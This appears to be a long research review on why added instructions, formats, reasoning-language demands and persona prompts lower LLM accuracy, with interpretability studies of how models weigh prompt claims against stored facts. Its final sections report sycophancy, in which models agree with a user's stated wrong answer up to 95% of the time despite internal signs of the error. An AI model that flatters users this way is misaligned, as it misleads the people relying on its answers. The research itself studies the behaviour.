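| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
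| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |

Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters kept between 65% and 82% on average. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, made some elementary mistakes. One problem asked how many crabs three people had altogether, and the requirements included writing at least 18 sentences, using clear headings and avoiding the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

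### Correcting for lucky answers

These percentages overstate the harm because the experiment includes only questions the model first got right. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model always solves 50, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half the time, depending on small details of wording. It gets 60 right at first. If a harmless change of wording then changes which of those 20 it solves, the model will solve about 55 of the original 60, or 92%. It will also solve about five questions that it first got wrong, but the experiment leaves those out.

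Qi, Peng and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, so repeating a question word for word should give nearly the same answer. But adding requirements changes the wording, which can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right when the model is uncertain. For six models, they also rewrote the mathematics questions to be as long as the versions with requirements, without changing the meaning, which helps correct for this effect.

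| Model | Still solved after paraphrase | Still solved with requirements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

The loss after paraphrasing, which the paper calls negligible, averages 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points lost with requirements. The difference, 5.2 points on average, is a better estimate of the harm the requirements do. It shows no clear trend with model size, although the uncorrected averages for Qwen2.5 models rise steadily from 64% at 1.5 billion parameters to 78% at 72 billion. Smaller models solve fewer questions, so more of their successes may be due to luck.

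Qi, Peng and colleagues made this check only in mathematics. The correction would probably be larger for multi-hop questions, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally answered only 45% of them correctly, and many of those answers may have been uncertain. We therefore can't conclude that the requirements caused all of the model's 15-point loss.

### Why satisfied requirements do harm

Some of the losses occurred even though the model's reasoning was sound. In mathematics, reasoning models in particular often found the right solution but left out a unit or put the answer in the wrong form. In one programming problem, an instruction required function or variable names containing the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code but followed this instruction by adding the word to the function name it had been told to use, so the tests could no longer find the function.

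If each requirement used up part of a limited resource, five should do much more harm than one. The next table compares the effects of one and five requirements, averaged over the 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The last column gives the range across the five types of requirement.

| Task | Still solved with all five | Still solved with one |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 87.5 to 90.4 |
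| Multi-hop questions | 68.4 | 70.1 to 77.4 |
| Code | 63.9 | 70.0 to 87.4 |

In mathematics, one requirement did nearly as much harm as five. If each type of requirement had made the models fail its own random set of questions, only about 57% of questions would still have been answered correctly with all five. The requirements must mostly have affected the same questions, presumably those where the model was already close to failing. In code, the harm seems to grow more as requirements are added, perhaps because each one is another chance to break a program.

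Another experiment on mathematics increased the number of required keywords from 1 to 16. Accuracy fell mainly over the first five keywords and then levelled off, while the models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average. This also looks more like added instructions disrupting fragile answers than a load that grows with every instruction. Putting the requirements first, or telling the models to prioritize a correct solution, did not reliably help.

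Qi, Peng and colleagues suggest that models pay too much attention to the requirements. At each step of an answer, they took the tokens that together received half of the attention and measured how over-represented the requirements were among them. In seven models, this score was higher in failed mathematics answers than in correct ones, and the gap widened towards the end. But the extra attention could be a result of the failure, because a model that has already gone wrong may attend to its instructions more often. Changing the attention directly would show which comes first.

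The researchers also compared models that different developers had trained from the same base model. The figures are again the percentage of previously solved mathematics questions that each model still solved.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on direct answers | Fine-tuned on long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.3 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.3 | 88.8 | 92.1 |
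| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 75.2 | 88.0 |

Reinforcement learning does best in every row, but some of these models may have kept their accuracy by ignoring the requirements. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning scored only 29% and 53%, compared with 54% and 87% for the models trained on direct answers. The 14B and Llama models trained by reinforcement learning followed instructions about as well as their counterparts, and their advantage in the table was only 1.8 points for the 14B model and 0.8 for the Llama model.

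Requirements that a model's own answer already satisfied also lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy under a requirement isn't by itself evidence that contradicting a default is harmful. The loss of about 5% of solved mathematics questions is of the same order as many of the losses reported for JSON and similar formats. However, a requirement taken from one answer may depart slightly from the default. A model that happened to write 18 sentences might usually write 12, and would then have to work towards 18.

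### Reasoning in a language the model would not choose

Opposing a default could still do extra harm, and the language a model reasons in is a good test case. Many open reasoning models reason in English or Chinese whatever language the user writes in. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six such models to reason in each of 11 languages. The models often did not follow the instruction, so the researchers also began the reasoning for them with a sentence in the required language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French."

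The table shows results for four of the six models on competition mathematics (AIME) and science questions (GPQA), averaged over the languages. In each pair, the first figure is with the instruction alone, and the second is with the opening sentence added.

| Model | AIME: reasoning in the required language | AIME: accuracy | GPQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 |
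| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 |

These losses are much larger than those from satisfied requirements in mathematics. Selecting lucky answers can't explain them, because the comparison covers all the questions. On easier school mathematics, the two 32B models changed little, one gaining 1.5 points and the other losing 3.5. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that an opening phrase of this kind also lowered the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, in languages other than English on four of six tests, by about 12 points on two of them.

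The losses could come from overriding the default or from the models being worse at reasoning in the new language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful control by applying the same method to English. It tested eight open models on multiple-choice general knowledge questions in 15 languages, always asking for reasoning in the language of the question. The table shows the results for six of those languages, averaged over the models.

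| Language | Share of reasoning in that language: instructed | Forced | Accuracy: instructed | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 96 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| Spanish | 42 | 86 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| French | 31 | 89 | 59.8 | 58.4 |
| German | 32 | 86 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Swahili | 16 | 87 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| Yoruba | 12 | 88 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

An opening instruction to use English, which the models did anyway, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Forcing French changed the language of most of the reasoning but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, while forcing Yoruba lowered it by 9.9 points. French and German changed the language to a similar extent but led to very different losses, so the extent of the override doesn't predict the harm well. Swahili and Yoruba are much rarer than French in training data, so lack of skill is a plausible reason for the largest losses. But that rarity also makes them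 improbable under the prior, so the effect of low skill is hard to separate from the effect of overriding the default.

The results behind the averages also vary widely. With forced reasoning, Qwen3-32B fell from 68% to 55% in French but rose from 58% to 73% in Hindi. In Yoruba, the two smallest models scored 9% and 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of their answers must have been missing or unreadable. Other scores may be too high. *ExpLang* (2026) points out that models that still reason partly in English score higher than they would if they followed the instruction fully.

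### Whether practice removes the loss

Training should reduce a lack of skill but might not reduce a lasting conflict with the default. Qi, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B DeepSeek model on 100 or 250 mathematics solutions translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the required language much more often, but its accuracy still fell, and the larger training set barely helped.

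Much longer training leaves a smaller gap. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models for 500 steps of reinforcement learning in 11 languages. It rewarded one version of each model for reasoning in English and the other for reasoning in the language of the question, and rewarded both for correct answers. On languages used in training, the English version scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German, which again suggests that familiarity matters.

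This comparison leaves out attempts to override the strongest defaults. Dobler and colleagues trained a model to reason in a language only if at least 2.5% of its original reasoning texts already used that language, because otherwise the model would earn the reward too rarely. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) shows what can happen without such a starting point. After a short round of fine-tuning on Japanese reasoning and 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B used Japanese in only 3% of its reasoning, and only when the task asked for Japanese. A version further pretrained on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

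Jinnai's scores don't fit a simple conflict with the default. The Japanese-reasoning model was competitive with English-reasoning ones on most English tests, where it departed furthest from its default, but fell behind on Japanese versions of the science and mathematics tests. Jinnai suspects the training mixture, in which the reasoning was in Japanese but most of the tasks were in English. The model also scored 86% on a test of Japanese cultural bias, compared with 98% for the model it came from, and did worse on translated questions about everyday morality from English speakers. Its training had consisted largely of mathematics, code and logic, so forgetting could explain these drops even if reasoning in Japanese did not itself make the answers worse.

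*MET* (2026) found that training had a similar effect on moral reasoning. Asking a model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.2 points on average, while training combined with the same request raised it by 2.0. Training can therefore remove much of the loss, at least where the model already has some ability in the language. The few points still lost in Dobler and colleagues' results might come from a lasting conflict, but weaker pretraining in those languages would also explain them.

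### When extra reasoning helps a model follow instructions

If following an instruction uses up serial steps, letting the model write out its reasoning first should help. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested this on five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which can answer either directly or after thinking. Both modes used the same weights and the same task, again IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check. The score doesn't otherwise measure the quality of the answer.

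Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every instruction met by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Senthil Kumar grouped the instruction types by whether they improved or got worse. The ones that improved, by 5.3 points overall, mostly required counting or planning, such as reaching a word count or using a letter a certain number of times. The ones that got worse, by 8.5 points, required an exact form, such as avoiding commas, writing only in capitals or answering in a particular language.

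The groups were based on the Qwen3 results, so the contrast between them in Qwen3 is partly due to how they were chosen. Senthil Kumar's tests of four Hunyuan models with the same groups are better evidence. In those models, thinking raised scores in the planning group by 11 to 20 points and lowered scores in the exact-form group by 5 to 10.

Length explains much of the harm. Thinking raised the average length of final answers, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to use a comma by mistake. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact forms shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the pairs where thinking changed the length most, so it may also remove some of the real effect.

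Many of the exact-form instructions oppose a stylistic default throughout the answer. Extra serial steps don't seem to help models follow them, so a lack of such steps probably isn't why the models make mistakes. Extra steps do help with instructions that require counting or planning, but those instructions add work more than they contradict a habit.

Senthil Kumar also used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the same part from another run. For each instruction that a model followed in only one mode, the patch copied one component's output at one layer from the successful run into the failed one. The patches applied only while the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything. For 52% of the exact-form failures, at least one patch fixed the failure, compared with 31% of the planning failures. This fits the idea that planning depends more on the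 written reasoning. But the patches copied between modes in opposite directions for the two groups, and an instruction that the model followed in only one mode may be a borderline case that almost any small disturbance could fix.

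## Persona prompts and accuracy

A persona prompt assigns a model a role, as in "You are a mathematician", and leaves it to infer what that role implies. Many users add expert personas hoping for better answers, but a persona can also lower accuracy.

A persona prompt could lower accuracy in three ways. The model may imitate someone who would not know the answer. For example, a model told to play a small child is following the prompt when it gets an equation wrong. The persona may also distract the model by shifting its probabilities towards other answers, as any irrelevant text might. Or staying in character may take up capacity that the task needs, whether layers, room in the residual stream or output tokens.

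If a persona prompt lowers accuracy because the model imitates the persona, accuracy should fall only for personas that know too little, and more capable models might imitate them more convincingly. If the prompt lowers accuracy by distracting the model, neutral text of the same length should do the same. If playing a persona uses up capacity, even an expert persona should lower accuracy, especially on hard tasks and in small models.

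*Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an early paper on the subject, reports that assigning a persona can bring out implicit biases in a model's reasoning. The model may be imitating the answers it predicts a certain kind of person would give, whether or not the prediction is fair.

### Personas that should know less

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Each persona had one attribute, such as a level of education, a field of expertise, a name or a favourite colour. The baseline was the same question with no persona.

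Each step up in the persona's education, on a six-level scale from uneducated to graduate, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole scale. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the scale most closely, in 51 to 88% of tasks. The persona's education mostly made no significant difference in the smaller Llama and Gemma models and in all the Qwen models. Imitation of the persona explains this pattern better than a shortage of capacity, which would have affected the small models most.

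*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500 with 16 personas. With 15 of them, the model scored between 70.8% (kindergartener) and 72.6% (carpenter), with the mathematics expert at 71.8%. Variation between repeated runs would produce a spread nearly that large even if those personas had no effect. Only a persona described as "dumb" fell outside that range, at 67.5%. The comparison doesn't include a run without a persona, so it would not reveal a loss common to all 16.

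### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested 12 names and 6 favourite colours, which should not affect the answer to a mathematics problem. For each task, they compared the model's performance under the worst name or colour with its performance without a persona. The worst one had a significant and usually harmful effect in 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The largest drop was almost 30 points.

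Picking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the harm. If names had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, at least one name would seem significantly harmful in about a quarter of tasks. A regression that averaged over the personas avoided this bias and still showed that names and colours lowered accuracy. The harm from the worst name or colour did not vary significantly with model size. A sentence such as "Your favorite color is green" gives the model hardly anything to maintain while it works, so distraction is a more natural explanation than a lack of capacity.

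Llama 3.1 8B normally runs with a default system prompt. When Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) replaced it with an empty one in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. Some of the accuracy loss from persona prompts may therefore come from replacing the default prompt.

### Whether expert personas lower accuracy

Expert personas are the best test of the capacity explanation, because an expert should know the answer. The studies' results for these personas conflict. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with personas that another model had written for each question, and the moderately specialised experts among these improved its accuracy in 37% of tasks and harmed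 it in none. But with highly specialised experts, Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many.

Hu and colleagues found that every version of their personas lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% on MMLU without a persona, 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a STEM expert", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The next table compares five models. The matched persona is the one chosen for each group of subjects. The last column averages over 12 personas, including a storyteller and a safety monitor.

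| Model | Default prompt | Matched persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

For two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and miscellaneous, Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" persona instead of an expert one. All of Qwen2.5-7B's loss in the table comes from those two groups. Its scores in science and the humanities were the same with the matched persona as without it, although the paper's text describes losses in all four groups.

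Llama's large drop in accuracy also looks suspicious. With the helpful-assistant persona, Llama scored 68.0% on miscellaneous subjects but 21.8% on social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing. A technical fault or a bias towards one answer letter seems a more likely cause than a loss of knowledge confined to social science.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates an instruction-following mode that impairs factual recall. If so, instruction following and recall would have to compete within the layers or the residual stream, because the models generated no text in this test and the researchers only compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. But a persona that slightly shifted those probabilities would cause the same drop in accuracy without using up any resource, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

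Personas sometimes improved longer answers. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers from 1 to 10, matched personas raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.60 in science and 0.40 in reasoning, but lowered it by 0.65 in programming. For extracting information from text, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 0.65 in one place and 0.20 in another. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.65 points on extraction but lost 0.15 on writing, while Mistral 7B lost points in all eight categories. Each category has only ten questions, so many of these differences may be chance. The science gain may also reflect presentation, since Hu and colleagues say the persona steers the model towards a format the grader prefers.

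### Model size and signs of conflict

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive Enhancement* that stronger models gain more from expert personas. They told each model that it was an expert in the question's subject and asked for only the letter of the answer.

| Model | MMLU-Redux: no persona | Expert | MMLU: no persona | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
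| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 58.8 | 58.9 |

The researchers attribute this to model capacity, meaning general ability. Among the Qwen3 models, the benefit does rise with size, but even the smallest loses almost nothing. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on MMLU-Redux, gains slightly. Qwen3-4B's scores on individual MMLU-Redux subjects changed more than its average, in both directions. It improved in 14 subjects and got worse in 12, including a 9-point drop in anatomy. This is roughly what we would expect if the persona mainly changed low-confidence answers.

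Zhuang and colleagues also looked for signs of conflict inside three of the Qwen3 models. They converted the state after each layer into next-token probabilities and calculated the entropy of those probabilities with and without the persona. The difference in entropy was close to zero in the first 16 layers. Between layers 20 and 35, it fluctuated strongly in the 4B and 8B models but stayed close to zero in the 14B model.

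They interpret the fluctuations as confusion about the persona in weaker models. The fluctuations might also mean that the smaller models were processing the persona in layers they needed for the question. But they barely affected accuracy, since the persona changed the 4B and 8B models' scores by only 0.2 and 0.3 points on the same benchmark. An irrelevant sentence might have caused similar fluctuations.

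Oh and colleagues' results look more favourable to the capacity explanation at first. They divided each model's accuracy with its worst persona by its accuracy with its best, so a ratio of 1 means the choice of persona made no difference. On MATH500, the ratio rose from 0.50 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 70 billion in the Llama models, and from 0.50 at 1 billion to 0.92 at 27 billion in Gemma 3. Most of the Qwen3 models scored above 0.95.

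However, as with required formats, the same effect can look larger in a weaker model. If a persona halves the odds of a right answer, the ratio is 0.83 for a model that would otherwise score 80%, but 0.54 for one that would otherwise score 15%. Personas such as "dumb" also lower the ratio because the model imitates someone who gets answers wrong, so a low ratio need not mean that the model lacked capacity.

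### Harder problems and longer personas

The evidence on difficulty is weak. On AIME 2024, which is much harder than MATH500, Llama 3.3 70B's ratio fell to 0.71. But the test has only 30 problems, and random variation between runs would alone produce a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of 16 personas, close to the actual gap of 8. The worst persona this time was an undergraduate, at 20%, while the "dumb" one scored 22%. Oh and colleagues also separated easy from medium programming problems, but Llama 3.1 8B solved only about 2% of the medium ones, which left little accuracy to lose.

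Hu and colleagues found that longer personas reduced factual accuracy more, as would be expected if personas use up capacity, but Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite. They took seven subjects in which a one-sentence expert persona had lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 5.6 points. A fuller description of the expert reduced the average loss to 1.9 points, and the fullest reduced it to 0.7. However, they had chosen these subjects because the one-sentence persona did poorly on them, so almost any new prompt would probably have done better.

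They also tried repeating the same expert prompt several times, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 76.7% to 81.9% in the best of eight prompt languages. Repetition can help a model for reasons unrelated to personas, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added line of persona text uses up something the task needs.

Neither study included a length-matched control, such as a neutral paragraph in place of the persona, and Zhuang and colleagues leave this to future work. The closest thing to such a control is the set of names and colours that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, which add about as much text as a short expert persona. The names and colours lowered accuracy on average, while expert personas tended to raise it, so length alone can't explain the difference.

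Luz de Araujo and colleagues also had models answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. If the persona interferes with the task while the model works out its answer, this method should help, as delayed formatting did. It made models with at least 70 billion parameters less sensitive to names and colours, but smaller models did worse. Revising also lets a model replace a right answer with a wrong one, which may have outweighed any benefit.

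### Training a model to use personas without losing accuracy

If a persona lowers accuracy by persistently using up some of the model's capacity, the loss should be hard to train away. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. Their method, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to each problem, and they tested the model with personas not used in training. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions rewritten in the persona's voice. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and how well the model stayed in character in role-play, as scored by language models.

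| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions in character | 24.8 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning, no personas | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning should narrow the accuracy gap between personas even if the model learns nothing about the personas themselves. In the ideal solution, the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every persona. If that factor is 10, accuracies of 30% and 50% become 81% and 91%, and the ratio between them rises from 0.60 to 0.89.

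The actual improvement was much smaller. Raising average accuracy from 42.5% to 47.1% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2, which would raise the worst persona's accuracy from 28.6% to only about 33%. Training without personas produced roughly that result. Training with them did much better, so the model must have learned something more specific about handling personas. A model of the same size could therefore have avoided much of the original loss.

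It is less clear that the model learned to do mathematics in character. Oh and colleagues tested whether it stayed in character using separate role-play questions, and it may have learned to drop the persona when given a mathematics problem. Their theory gives a reason to expect this, since the reward depends only on the final answer and training therefore favours whichever style most often leads to a correct one.

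An earlier comparison in the same paper suggests that this can happen. Another model compared MATH500 solutions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B wrote in the persona of a kindergartener, and judged Llama's more childlike in 50% of pairs and Qwen's more childlike in 33%. Only Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else. Applying the same test to Llama 3.1 8B before and after PerMix-RLVR would show whether it still sounds like a kindergartener when it gets the mathematics right.

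## Where models override a stored answer when the prompt contradicts it

Given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", a model can answer with the city it learned in pretraining or the city in the prompt. If it answers "Rome", it may have retrieved "Paris" and then replaced it, which would take extra layers, or it may never have retrieved "Paris" at all. Accuracy alone can't show which happened, so researchers have looked inside the network, mostly using prompts like this one that contradict something the model learned in pretraining.

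### Reading the layers with the logit lens

To choose a token, a model takes the residual stream after the last layer, rescales it and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer:

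probabilities after layer l = softmax(W × Norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l at the last position in the prompt, Norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the unembedding matrix. Computing the scores after every layer gives one curve for "Paris" and one for "Rome". Suppose "Paris" scores 2 higher than "Rome" after layer 18 of 32, but 3 lower after layer 25. If the network had stopped at layer 18, "Paris" would have been e², or about 7, times as likely as "Rome". If it had stopped at layer 25, "Rome" would have been e³, or about 20, times as likely as "Paris", so the layers in between reversed the order.

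The same calculation works for a single *attention head*. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Since the residual stream is a sum, multiplying one head's contribution by W shows roughly how much that head directly raises or lowers each city's score.

The lens detects answers only in the form that the last layer uses. If neither city is readable at layer 10, the network may still hold "Paris" in some other form. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, warn that the lens can be misleading in early layers for a similar reason. Even if "Paris" is readable at layer 18, the later layers may not use it.

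### Testing causes with activation patching

Activation patching uses three runs to test whether an internal state affects the answer. In the first, the model reads a prompt that says the capital is Paris, and the researcher saves its internal states. In the second, the model reads the same prompt with Rome in place of Paris. The third repeats the second, except that the researcher replaces one state, such as the output of one attention head, with the state saved from the first run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

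Let Δ be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_Rome) / (Δ_Paris − Δ_Rome)

If Δ is 6 in the first run, −2 in the second and 4 after the patch, the restoration is (4 + 2) / (6 + 2), or 75%. A restoration of zero means the patch did nothing, and a negative value means it pushed the model further towards "Rome".

A large restoration shows that the state influences the answer, which the lens can't show. But the result depends on where the patch goes, since replacing the whole vector after the last layer always produces "Paris", whatever the earlier layers did. A head that seems unimportant may also still contribute, because other heads can compensate when it is patched. Neither method measures what the layers could have done for another task.

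### Facts that the prompt contradicts

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used the prompt above with 248 countries, pairing each with the capitals of the others. Pythia-1.4B gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the stored capital 43% of the time. The researchers looked for attention heads that favoured one of the two cities and multiplied their output by a constant. Multiplying the output of one of the model's 384 heads, in layer 15, by −0.7 raised the prompt's share of answers to 86% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut the stored capital's share to 4%.

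A negative factor reverses a head's effect rather than just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the stored capital's lead, a factor of −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4, a change of 3.4, compared with 2 for switching the head off. The head may therefore matter less in normal operation than the result suggests. It also mainly promotes geographical words, rather than acting as a general switch between memory and prompt. The same change failed on a dataset of more varied facts, where both the stored answer and the prompt's answer became rarer.

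Ortu and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the prompt's answer (here "Google") to the stored answer ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the effect favoring the stored answer. They attended to the prompt's answer and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of the stored one. Removing both heads cut the share of stored answers from 4.1% to 0.7%, while multiplying their attention to the prompt's answer by five raised it to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

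In these models, late suppression favours the stored fact, so it can't explain why the model gives the prompt's answer. The suppression may have little to do with facts. Ortu and colleagues cite earlier work by McDougall and others in which the same two GPT-2 heads suppressed copying from the text in general. In the average lens curves, the scores of both answers rise from below 1 in early layers to about 15 at the end, and the prompt's answer pulls ahead after the fifth layer. The curves don't show "Apple" taking the lead and then losing it.

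These models are small and old by current standards. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the work on capitals with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact. In every model family, the lens clearly separated the two answers only in the second half of the network. Other findings were less stable. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the stored answer by 80 percentage points or more. Post-training lowered that rate by 13 points on average in Qwen3 models and raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

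Fouilhé and colleagues also report that, in earlier work on the dataset they used, a head that promotes the stored answer could switch to promoting the prompt's answer when the conflict changed slightly. The heads identified for one prompt may therefore not play the same role in another. The smallest models, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so when they repeated the author given in the prompt, this was not evidence that they had overridden a stored fact.

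### When a user states a wrong answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It resembles the conflict over capitals, except that the false claim is presented as the user's opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Before each question, they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer.

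On average, the models gave the user's answer 64% of the time, ranging from 47% to 95%. This rate includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so not all of these answers replaced a correct one. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, but "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe".

The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They rescaled the four letters' scores at each layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. In the first ten layers, neither the correct letter nor the user's scored clearly higher. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct letter began to score higher on the plain question, and the user's letter began to score higher when the prompt included the opinion.

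When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the opinion seems to have prevented the known answer from forming rather than replacing it afterward. The user's answer emerged at about the same depth as the correct answer does when the prompt contains no opinion, so there is little sign that agreeing with the user took extra layers. Because the curves are averages over many questions, they could hide a minority in which the correct answer led for a few layers.

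The KL divergence between the two prompts' predictions rises sharply only after the preference has changed. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a second stage, in which the model's internal representation shifts. But the delay may come from the measures themselves, since rescaling turns even a tiny lead into a preference score of 1, while KL divergence stays small until the letters have substantial probability.

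Their patching experiment gives limited evidence about where in the model the opinion takes effect. Copying a state from the plain question into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%. But the researchers patched at layer 32, the last layer, where they had measured the largest KL divergence and where the state already contains a nearly finished answer. Patching around layer 16 would have been a better test.

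### Whether the model registers the error

A network can contain a signal that a claim is false even if the correct answer never becomes its top prediction. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for this signal in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between trivia questions where the user stated a wrong answer and those where the user stated a right one. A second ranking used false and true statements with no user involved. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both rankings. The median overlap across models was 67%.

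Some overlap is expected, since both comparisons set a false claim against a true one. By itself, the overlap suggests that the same heads respond to falsehood whether or not a user is asserting it. A more direct test of what the heads do is to silence them. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads that detect a falsehood also drive agreement with it, but if they did, silencing them should have reduced agreement. They seem instead to reduce agreement with wrong users, much as the late heads in GPT-2 favour the stored fact.

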